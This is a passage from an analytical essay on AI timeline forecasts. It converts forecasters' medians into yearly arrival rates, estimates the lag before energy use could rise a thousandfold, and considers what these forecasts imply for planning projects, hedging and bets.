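Erdil, who is otherwise cautious, jumped from 30% to 95% because he took the last stage to mean AI doing nearly all the work of running an AI company, which he thought would already require AGI. If AI could automate only the research, he might not raise his estimate at all. So he doubted that AI good at AI research would necessarily be good at everything else, and someone with that doubt should also expect a long lag before AI transforms industry.

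#### What they said later

Cotra moved her forecast much earlier. She wrote in a later comment that AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. Tests she had funded, which she thought would last two or three years, looked likely to last only 12 to 18 months. But she still had no agent that could reliably book a flight or a restaurant, which she had expected agents to do before they could handle hour-long coding tasks.

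In a comment under Habryka's debate, Erdil also said that progress had been faster than he expected, and he cut his remote-work median from 40 years to 30. By April 2025 it was about 20 years.

Kokotajlo judged in 2026 that the world had roughly reached the mid-2025 stage of his scenario, although models still lacked true continual learning. According to the table, Erdil should then have put the chance of AGI within a few years at 30%. He didn't, because he thought he must have imagined something more impressive when he gave that number. He had complained during the debate that the stages were too vague to check.

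Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within another year, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three years after that. He expected energy use to reach 1,000 times its 2023 level around then or shortly afterwards. He thought energy use would still be ordinary in 2027 and that almost all of the increase would come later, whereas a reader who wanted to bet against him had assumed steady growth from 2023 to 2031.

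Erdil's 114-year gap is harder to interpret, because the gap between two medians can be far longer than anyone expects construction to take. He gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote work would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Suppose he also thought there was a one-in-three chance that capable AI would never lead to a thousandfold rise in energy use. His energy median would then fall in the 2160s, even if the rise immediately followed capable AI in every other case.

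His later views suggest a much shorter lag. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, says they expect AGI in 2045 or later, with the economy doubling every year afterwards. If energy use also doubled every year, it would pass the thousandfold threshold about ten years after that growth began.

### Ten doublings

A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes is

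ln 1,000 ÷ ln(1 + g)

| Growth in energy use | Time per doubling | Time to 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 350 years |
| 4.6% a year | 15 years | 154 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 10 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 10 months |

The 4.6% row matches Erdil's median, since 2177 is 154 years after the debate. Even that forecast implies a big change, because energy use has never grown that fast for long. According to figures a reader posted under the debate, the quickest doubling so far took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, and the next one took 40. Kokotajlo's schedule leaves about three years for ten doublings, or one every three and a half months.

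The same reader gave a thousandfold rise within 10 to 20 years less than a 0.1% chance, partly because people need five to ten years to build a large power plant. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes an economy much like today's, while he was imagining a million superintelligences running a whole country's industry. The historical record is very weak evidence about that kind of economy, though it is good evidence about one like today's. But the reader is right that each of the ten doublings would require building physical things.

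If capable AI raised growth in energy use to 30% a year, a rate economists would call explosive, energy use would still take 26 years to rise a thousandfold. Erdil thought in 2023 that regulation, caution and shortages of capital might prevent even a tenfold speedup in economic growth, with a probability well below 50% but not negligible.

### Is there room on Earth?

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (1.8 × 10¹³ watts). AI data centres account for very little of this, and the 117 gigawatts that RAND expects them to need by 2028 would still be under 1%. A thousandfold rise in humanity's total would bring it to 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere (about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts).

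Solar panels on the ground would have to cover about 490 million square kilometres, or 95% of the Earth's surface including the oceans, to supply 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts. This assumes that they convert 20% of the sunlight reaching the surface, which averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, all latitudes and all weather, so each square metre of panel produces 37 watts. Covering a tenth of the land would supply only about 30 times today's use, which is five doublings.

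Nuclear power needs much less space, but almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Spread over the whole planet, 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts is 35 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4. To radiate the extra heat away, the Earth would have to warm by roughly 9°C, before counting effects such as additional water vapour that would make it worse. (Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.)

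So energy use could double about seven times on Earth with nuclear power before the waste heat had the same warming effect as doubling carbon dioxide. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, and the last three would mostly have to happen in space unless whoever was in charge accepted overheating the planet. Habryka's question counts all the energy that humanity or its descendants use, including in space.

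In orbit, the same panels could produce about 270 watts per square metre around the clock. Reaching the threshold would then take 66 million square kilometres of panels. At one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh 66 billion tonnes, about 35 years of the world's current steel production. Rockets launch only a few thousand tonnes a year, so most of this material would probably have to come from the Moon or asteroids. A forecast that extends the growth of factories on Earth until energy use has risen a thousandfold leaves out the time needed to set up industry in space.

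The usual yardstick for energy use on this scale comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who classified civilisations by their power in 1964. Carl Sagan later turned his three types into a continuous scale,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

where P is power in watts. A Type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts and a Type II civilisation uses 10²⁶, a little less than the output of a star like the Sun. Humanity is at 0.73 today, and a thousandfold increase would take it to 1.03, so Habryka's energy question asks almost exactly when civilisation will reach Type I.

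### Adding the lag to an arrival rate

Suppose capable AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives within 15 years is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. If energy use always passes the threshold exactly ten years later, AI has to arrive within the first *five* years for this to happen by year 15. The chance is then 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. In general, if F(t) is the chance that capable AI arrives within t years and the lag is L,

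chance of passing the energy threshold within t years = F(t − L)

Nobody knows the lag that precisely. If it varies, the chance is the average of F(t − L) over all possible lags, weighted by their probability. A simple version gives the lag a 10% chance of ending each year, and so an average length of about nine and a half years. The lag then works exactly like one more step in the earlier model of remaining breakthroughs.

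Energy use may also never pass the threshold. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the forecaster Matthew Barnett was only 70 or 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything and cheap to run would raise economic growth above 30% a year. Based roughly on his doubt, the last column below assumes a 25% chance that energy use never passes the threshold.

| Years from now | Capable AI | Energy threshold, fixed ten-year lag | Energy threshold, varying lag | Varying lag, 25% chance of never |
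|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% | 28% | 21% |
| 15 | 79% | 41% | 47% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% | 62% | 47% |
| 30 | 96% | 88% | 82% | 62% |

The median wait is under seven years for capable AI, about 16 for the energy threshold with either kind of lag, and nearly 22 in the last column. A varying lag is sometimes very short, which makes an early date possible, but it also makes a very late date more likely.

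With a varying lag, the arrival rate for the energy threshold starts at zero. After five years it is still below 4% a year, even though the rate for capable AI is 10% a year throughout. A forecaster can therefore think capable AI is very likely in the late 2020s and that a thousandfold rise in energy use before 2030 has almost no chance. Even Kokotajlo's median date for the energy threshold was after the end of the decade. If the rate for capable AI peaks around 2030, a varying lag would produce a lower and much broader peak for energy in the 2030s or 2040s.

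The table also treats the lag as independent of when AI arrives, which is probably wrong. If capable AI doesn't arrive until 2045, companies will have had 20 more years to build robots and solar panels, and the lag should be shorter. It should also be shorter if AI automates its own research and soon becomes much better than people at designing factories.

Averaging people's forecasts of AI and of the lag separately creates another problem, because it can combine one person's AI date with another person's lag. Suppose one person expects AI in 4 years with a lag of 4 years, and another expects it in 40 years with a lag of 114 years. If you give their views equal weight, the energy threshold is either 8 or 154 years away. If you average the AI dates and the lags separately, you also get thresholds 44 and 118 years away, which neither person believes.

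Part of the lag could pass before any construction starts. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the time between AI able to handle 90% of knowledge work and AI that clearly outthinks the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than one year, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. If a fast industrial expansion needs the smarter AI, this gap alone would cut the 79% in the example to about 50%.

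### How fast could factories and robots double?

The rest of the lag depends on how quickly an economy run by AI could build more of itself. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a "rough research note" for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this expansion to start after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. They divide it into three stages.

At first, AI would tell human workers what to do. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could double each worker's output, that better-run organisations could triple it, and that the number of manual workers could double. Together these would multiply total output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten. They think the world could reach that level within a few years.

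In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that with today's physical technology, and with AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom.

If the first stage takes three years and energy use rises tenfold with output, that completes 3.3 of the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold rise. At one doubling a year, the other 6.7 take nearly seven years, so the whole lag is about ten years. If robot makers learn from experience, so that each of those later doublings takes 20% less time than the one before, the lag is about seven years.

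The first stage seems the least certain. A steel mill with better managers and twice as many workers still has the same furnaces, so a tenfold increase in output also needs a lot of new equipment. Output can also grow faster than energy use. If AI made the economy ten times as energy-efficient, output would have to rise 10,000-fold for energy use to rise a thousandfold, which takes another 3.3 doublings. A very efficient civilisation might never use that much energy, even if AI had transformed how people live.

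Real robot production gives a mixed picture. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the factories, and estimates how many robots manufacturers made in 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

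At its current growth rate, humanoid robot production would reach a billion a year in about eight years. But it is growing from a tiny base, and Epoch AI considers the growth of more established robot types a better guide. Robotic arms, the most established type in the table, would take 80 years to double ten times at eight years per doubling.

Sudden demand can speed up production growth. In the closest historical comparisons, such as the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. Epoch AI calculates that a similar boost would cut the doubling time to between five and eight months for four-legged robots and to between 10 and 16 months for mature types of robot. Ten doublings at the pace for mature types would take 8 to 13 years. This roughly agrees with the Forethought estimate without assuming that AI runs anything,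 although nobody has sustained wartime growth for ten doublings.

#### Could it take only weeks?

Davidson and Hadshar think it is reasonable to treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which the number of robots could eventually double, because a population of fruit flies can double in days. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that this is too slow, asking why evolution should have found the best possible doubling time when nobody thinks a cheetah's speed is the limit for machines. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week, which would produce a thousandfold increase in about ten weeks. They also discuss the limits that natural resources impose.

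For the first few doublings, the robotics industry is a much better comparison than insects. Flies show that matter can copy itself this quickly, but their food already exists, while a robot factory has to mine, refine and ship its materials. The factory's first copies will also depend on machines that people built for other purposes.

It is also unclear when AI could manage without human labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss when AI systems could keep increasing their own population if every person died. Cotra thinks this ability is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks AI may never have it. They disagree about today's humanoid robots and about how much of manufacturing depends on tacit knowledge, which workers have never written down, among other things. If Lee is right, energy use could still rise a thousandfold, but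 the supply of human workers would limit how fast.

### Being able to build it and building it

Most debate about what happens after AGI concerns how good AI will become. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho argue that people have neglected how hard particular technologies are to build. They quote Cotra's prediction that AI agents would develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of surpassing people. This combines the claim that AI will improve very quickly, which Denain and Ho find plausible, with the claim, which hardly anyone has tested, that enough brilliant workers could then build almost anything in a couple of years.

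They propose choosing one technology, specifying what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimating how long the work would take. Forecasters could repeat this with AI that works at human speed and AI that works a hundred times faster to see how much the answer changes. A lag estimated this way would be much more informative than one based on fruit flies, which they consider weak evidence because anyone can choose a different comparison. They also doubt that economic output is a good substitute, since measured growth could even fall under full automation.

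Denain and Ho found only one public example of this kind of analysis. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double within weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, solar power equal to today's total energy use could grow 30-fold in 20 weeks. By then the panels would cover a tenth of the land, and further growth would have to happen at sea or in space. Binder assumed the robots were already built, so his result shows only that the solar panels needn't be the slow part.

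Engineering studies of this kind have sometimes worked well. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, though his equation couldn't be used to predict how long that would take. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples, and that it is easier to show that a technology is possible than to say when it will exist.

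People who quote forecasts about Dyson spheres, swarms of solar collectors that would capture most of a star's light, often confuse the arrival of AI able to build one with the completion of the sphere itself. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. These figures correspond to a rate of about 2.3% a year up to the end of 2030 and 3.4% a year in the following decade. They don't include an estimate of how long construction would take.

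Building a complete Dyson sphere could take far longer than the thousandfold rise. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times what humanity uses, so energy use would have to double 44 times from today's level. AI that could start in 2040 would finish in 2084 if energy use doubled every year, or before the end of 2043 if it doubled every month.

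## What published forecasts imply for each year, and how long they leave to prepare

Nearly all forecasters publish a median year, a range or a probability for each year rather than an arrival rate, so readers have to work out the rate themselves. This matters because a forecast with an early median doesn't always have its highest rate in the 2020s. The same arithmetic gives the chance that a project will finish before transformative AI arrives.

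### A forecast that peaks in 2026

The clearest example of a peak in the 2020s is a list that Kokotajlo wrote in the comments under *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024). The post argued that people who expect AI to change the world enormously should usually save for retirement anyway. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when his probability of AGI would reach 50%. Another commenter asked how he spread out the rest, and he answered with a rough list:

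| Year | Probability he gave that year | Chance of no AGI before it | Implied arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| 2025 | 15% | 85% | 18% |
| 2026 | 15% | 70% | 21% |
| 2027 | 10% | 55% | 18% |
| 2028 | 5% | 45% | 11% |
| 2029 | 5% | 40% | 13% |
| 2030 | 3% | 35% | 9% |
| 2031 | 2% | 32% | 6% |

He also gave 2% to each year from 2032 to 2035, which leaves 22% for later dates or never. The rate peaks at 21% in 2026 and falls to 6% by 2031.

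Kokotajlo saw a case for making 2024 more likely than 2025, because failure in one year is evidence that the method won't work in the next. He also saw a case for the reverse, because projects usually take twice as long as people expect. One commenter thought his list gave too little probability to the years after 2026, because if $5 billion training runs gave mediocre results, companies could still afford bigger ones but might take years to try them. The commenter would have added about two percentage points a year for a decade.

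About seven months later, Kokotajlo cut his figure for 2024 from 15% to 5% and said the other years could be scaled up to compensate. Multiplying every later year by the same factor doesn't change each year's rate, because the probability still to come grows by that factor too, so the rate for 2026 stayed at 21%.

### Converting the other forecasts

Most forecasts give only a few dates. If a forecaster gives probability p by one date and q by another date n years later, the average yearly rate between them is

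1 − [(1 − q)/(1 − p)]^(1/n)

Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's essay for Forethought divides it by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If such AI hasn't arrived before a term, the chance that it arrives during that term is 28% for the current one, 49% (35/72) for the next and 35% (13/37) for the one after. The current term had less than three years left when Ord wrote, and later terms last four years, so the yearly rates are about 11%, 15% and 10%.

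Kokotajlo's median is in 2030, so most of the second term's risk comes early. The rate has to be at least 17% a year in 2029 and 2030. His forecast therefore still peaks around the end of the decade, but later and lower than in his old list.

Ord's forecast gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. That works out to about 4% a year for five years, 6% a year from then until 2038, and 2% a year after that. The yearly chance is higher in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

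He thinks everyone should have a distribution about this broad, because informed people disagree so much that a narrow forecast requires believing that hardly any of your peers see things more clearly than you do. He suggests that combining the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice. If we convert their medians into constant yearly rates and weight them equally, the combined rate starts at 8% a year, then falls to about 5% after ten years without transformative AI and 3% after twenty, as in the earlier example with two possible rates.

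Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions* he gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe and no international pause. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, these figures imply an arrival rate of about 17% a year until then and about 6% a year afterwards.

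This apparent sharp peak depends on one round number. If he had said 15% instead of 25%, the early rate would be 10% a year and the next 7%. He also describes AGI arriving in 2031 as his most likely scenario, which is hard to reconcile with his percentiles. They put as much probability on the 18 months up to the end of 2027 as on the following seven years. He probably didn't intend a precise claim about the rate in 2027.

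Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, combines about 1,900 people's predictions of when the first "general AI system" will arrive. In late October 2026 the median was November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. These forecasts imply that, if the system hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving within a year is about 18% until March 2028, 14% from then until November 2030, and 11% from then until October 2036.

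The Metaculus threshold combines an odd set of criteria. According to Manifold's copy of the question, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the robotics requirement could delay the date. But the criteria don't cover long projects or new scientific insights, so a system could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The few dozen people who answered a related question expect the world economy to grow about 7% a year in the five years after AGI, which is far from explosive growth.

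The early Metaculus rate may also be too high. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that an easier threshold, "weakly general AI", would be reached by 23 September 2026. That date was already a month in the past, so some forecasters had evidently left probability on past dates. If 5% of the forecast for general AI is also on past dates, the rate until March 2028 is 15% instead of 18%. 80,000 Hours adds that people who forecast AI on Metaculus seem unusually interested in it.

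The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later forecast from a panel of AI experts, who estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

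The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The implied rate is 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2% for the rest of the century. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

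This nearly constant rate might not be any expert's view, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. For example, suppose one expert gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving this century, with a median year of 2032 if it does. A second expert answers 80% and 2070, and a third answers 50% and 2050. The medians are 80% and 2050, but none of the three experts gave that pair of answers.

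With these cautions, the forecasts imply the following yearly rates, each conditional on no earlier arrival:

| Forecast | Threshold | 2027 | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, February 2024 | AGI | 18% | 11% | 7% | not given |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 11% | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and other tests | 18% | 14% | 11% | not given |
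| Alexander, mid-2026 | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 17% | 6% | 6% | 6% (to 2045) |
| Ord, early 2026 | Could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | 3% | 5% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.4% |

The highest rate for 2027 is about ten times the lowest, but for 2036 to 2050 it is less than three times the lowest. So forecasters disagree mainly about the next few years. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s, even the forecasts that now put it soonest imply a rate of only about 6% a year.

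The forecasts differ in the near term partly because they use different thresholds. The panel's definition requires AI to be better than very good professionals in every non-physical occupation, while Alexander's allows it to fail at a tenth of knowledge-work jobs. But Ord's threshold isn't obviously harder to meet than Kokotajlo's, and their rates for 2028 to 2030 differ by a factor of three.

Amodei's predictions imply an even higher rate. Forethought quotes him as saying in February 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, the average rate is about 40% a year.

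### What quiet years do to a forecast

Forecasts with high early rates change most if AGI doesn't arrive. When the rate is constant, each year without AGI makes the median date one year later. Alexander's median would move much faster, from 2034 to about 2039 if 2027 ends without AGI and he doesn't change his mind about anything else, because the years with his highest rates will have passed.

The same thing happens to Kokotajlo's 2024 list, whose median was originally mid-2027. One year without transformative AI moves the median to mid-2028, two move it to the end of 2029, and three move it to spring 2033.

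He revised his forecast as evidence came in instead of mechanically following his own list. Around the end of 2024, he wrote in the comments under Habryka's debate that his median was still 2027. New foundation models had come out more slowly than he expected, but AI had improved faster on tests of acting independently. By early 2026, his median for AI matching top experts was 2030, close to the median the old list gives after two years without transformative AI. But his new distribution gives about a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, compared with 43% from the old list after those two years.

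Metaculus forecasters have departed even further from the later dates that waiting alone would imply. In August 2025, their median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was July 2032. Another 14 months without general AI should, on their own, have moved the median to about 2034. Instead it moved to November 2030, so what forecasters saw during those months made their median more than three and a half years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

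These estimates have changed a lot before. Forethought cites a graph in which the average wait Metaculus forecasters expected fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. If we treat those waits as medians, the equivalent constant chance of arrival rose from 1.4% to 13% a year. Either the evidence changed enormously or at least one of the forecasts was badly wrong.

#### Was the 2024 list wrong?

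If 2026 ends without AGI, it will be tempting to say that Kokotajlo's list failed. But the list gave a 55% chance to exactly that outcome. A rival who expected a steady 2% a year would have given it 94%. If you trusted the two forecasts equally at the start of 2024, your trust in the list should fall to

0.55/(0.55 + 0.94) ≈ 37%

Three years without AGI are therefore only slight evidence against the list. Even if AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the same calculation leaves your trust in the list at 22%. The list gives late dates a substantial probability, so a long wait alone can hardly refute it.

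AGI's arrival would be much stronger evidence than a year without it. The probability of arrival in 2026 is 15% in the list and 1.9% in the steady forecast, so if AGI arrived that year, your trust in the list should rise from one half to almost 90%.

Specific predictions about AI can settle disagreements sooner. Kokotajlo and Erdil found a test they could both accept. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he needed, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within 15. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't.

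The four years run out around the end of 2027. AI already writes most of Anthropic's approved code, so Kokotajlo looks likely to win. A win would be decent evidence for his view of coding agents, but weak evidence about whether the same systems can soon do 99% of remote jobs.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 also tend to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect scores to rise fast and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. According to Epoch AI, how well benchmarks measure that progress is a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, so checking who predicted the scores better can't settle their argument about when AGI will arrive.

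The expert panel was too cautious about the near future. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours around 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes only 1.4 doublings, or less than six months at the recent pace. The experts could still be right about AGI, but their estimate of 1.7% a year would be more convincing if they had expected this much progress and still arrived at that figure.

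### What if people disagree about whether it has arrived?

This scoring has so far assumed that everybody would recognize AGI when it came, which is already in doubt. Forethought mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued current frontier AI should count as AGI. Ord sets a higher bar but agrees that the question is "already debatable". One of Alexander's readers thought that Anthropic's model Fable already met his threshold of 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but another replied that Fable still gets stuck in loops and writes meaningless code.

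How well Kokotajlo's 2024 list has done depends heavily on this argument. If the *Nature* article is right, AGI arrived by early 2026 and the list did very well, but if it is wrong, the list has lost a little credibility. A small difference in the definition of AGI can therefore move your trust in the list from 37% to almost 90%.

Fixed tests such as the Metaculus criteria are easier to apply, but a system might pass them without changing much, or change the world while failing one of them. The expert panel's question avoids this problem by having the panel's members vote. That may be sensible, but it makes the forecast partly about when experts will change their minds, which could happen years after the technology exists.

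For planning, the date when AI starts to change the world matters more than the date when people agree that AGI exists. Ord warns against naming a single year for this. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but many people took it as a firm prediction, and if 2027 passes without major change, some will dismiss everyone who worried about early arrival.

### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a project takes L years to pay off, and transformative AI would make it useless. The chance that it pays off before transformative AI arrives is S(L), the survival probability from the first section. The project's expected value is its value if it pays off, multiplied by S(L).

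Ord applies this to writing a book. He needs about five years to plan a book, get a contract, write it, have it published and give readers at least a year to act on it. He gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He used to think that AI was too close for him to write another book.

With other people's rates, the book looks worse:

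| Forecast | Chance that a 3-year project finishes first | 5-year project | 10-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| Ord | 90% | 80% | 57% |
| Alexander | 69% | 61% | 45% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 69% | 47% | 26% |
| Metaculus | 59% | 45% | 25% |

These figures start from the date of each forecast, and the forecasts still use different thresholds. A book could easily stay useful after a system passes the Metaculus tests, so the Metaculus row is probably too pessimistic about real projects.

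The table also implies that, to be worth choosing over a project that pays off immediately, a ten-year project has to be about 1.8 times as valuable on Ord's numbers and four times as valuable on Kokotajlo's. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for when transformative AI might arrive.

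Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a long project can also be worth starting, but only if its benefit is unusually large. A student choosing between a five-year PhD and a job where she could do similar work immediately should choose the PhD only if it would make her more than twice as useful.

#### Projects that grow

Some slow projects gain value every year. Ord and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to give much of their income to help the poorest, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Hardly anyone had heard of AI governance ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

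Growth competes directly with the arrival rate. If a field grows 15% a year and the arrival rate is 4%, its size multiplied by the chance that it still has time to help grows by

1.15 × 0.96 ≈ 1.10

or 10% a year. At an arrival rate of 20% the multiplier is 0.92, so the expected benefit shrinks each year. For a field that keeps growing at 15%, the break-even rate is about 13%. Kokotajlo's rate for 2028 to 2030 is above this and Ord's is far below it, so they could reasonably disagree about whether to build a movement even if they agreed about everything else.

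Ord also notes that many fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, which gives immediate work in these areas an extra advantage. He thinks this is sometimes a bigger reason to act now than the risk of finishing too late.

### Should you plan for the early scenarios?

A planner can't choose whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares a planner who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. Governments also can't wait until the uncertainty goes away, because by then they would have time only for crude emergency measures.

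He recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on making the transition go well may give early arrival too much attention, and may be betting on it instead of hedging against it.

The usual argument for concentrating on early arrival is that each person's effort matters more, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and AI systems are more likely to take control from humanity. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares the expected impact of work, which it calls "leverage", in scenarios where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

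The note accepts both parts of the usual argument but gives reasons on the other side. With more time, people can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. Avoiding a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. The note estimates that this future is 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that the future is 55–90% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian countries would have more influence by 2045. These percentages come from the researchers' judgments about politics decades ahead and could easily be wrong.

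Forethought leaves out how likely each scenario is, but we can add this from the forecasts. Arrival between 2028 and 2035 is about six times as likely as arrival by the end of 2027 in Ord's forecast, 2.4 times as likely in the Metaculus forecast, and only 1.1 times as likely in Alexander's. If avoiding a takeover is worth 30–50% more in the later scenario, someone using Ord's forecast should concentrate on the earlier scenario only if she could reduce the risk eight or nine times as much in it. The required ratio is a little over three with the Metaculus forecast and about one and a half with Alexander's.

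This is crude, because the forecasts use thresholds other than full automation of AI research. But it explains why people who agree about the urgency of an early arrival can still choose different work. An experienced safety researcher who can start today could plausibly be three times as useful in the 2027 scenario, but nine times seems unlikely.

The best choice also depends on the kind of work. According to the note, people who can work directly on takeover risk should lean towards the early scenarios, while funders should lean somewhat later, since nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety before the end of 2027. Detailed plans that use today's safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives early. Talking to high-school students, supporting candidates for junior political offices, and helping to build an AI safety community in China take too long to help much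 by 2027. Work to improve the future after people have avoided a takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives more than ten years from now.

Some work that prepares for an early arrival stays useful if transformative AI comes late, because the researchers it trains can move on to other problems. Plans tailored to today's politics become less useful faster. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and other companies or China may lead the field. He would therefore compromise less to please the people who currently run companies and governments.

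### Bets, loans and pensions

Someone who really thinks that AI will probably arrive soon may still refuse to bet on it. In January 2025 a reader offered Kokotajlo a $10,000 bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo declined because he would win only in a world where money was much less useful to him.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a dollar after arrival is worth a fraction v of a dollar now, and the bet is at even odds. It is fair to the person betting on arrival when

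p × v = 1 − p, so p = 1/(1 + v)

If money loses 90% of its value to you, v is 0.1, and the bet is worth taking only if you are more than 91% sure that superintelligence will arrive in time. You could therefore expect it to arrive in time and still refuse the bet.

Kokotajlo suggested an arrangement without this problem. The reader would give him $10,000 immediately, and he would pay back $20,000 in 2028 unless AGI had arrived. But then he asked why he shouldn't just borrow $10,000 at a low interest rate. If he expects never to repay after AGI, that applies to both the bet and the loan, so his probability of AGI doesn't affect which is better. Doubling the money over four years is equivalent to 19% annual interest, so anyone who can borrow at a lower rate should prefer the loan.

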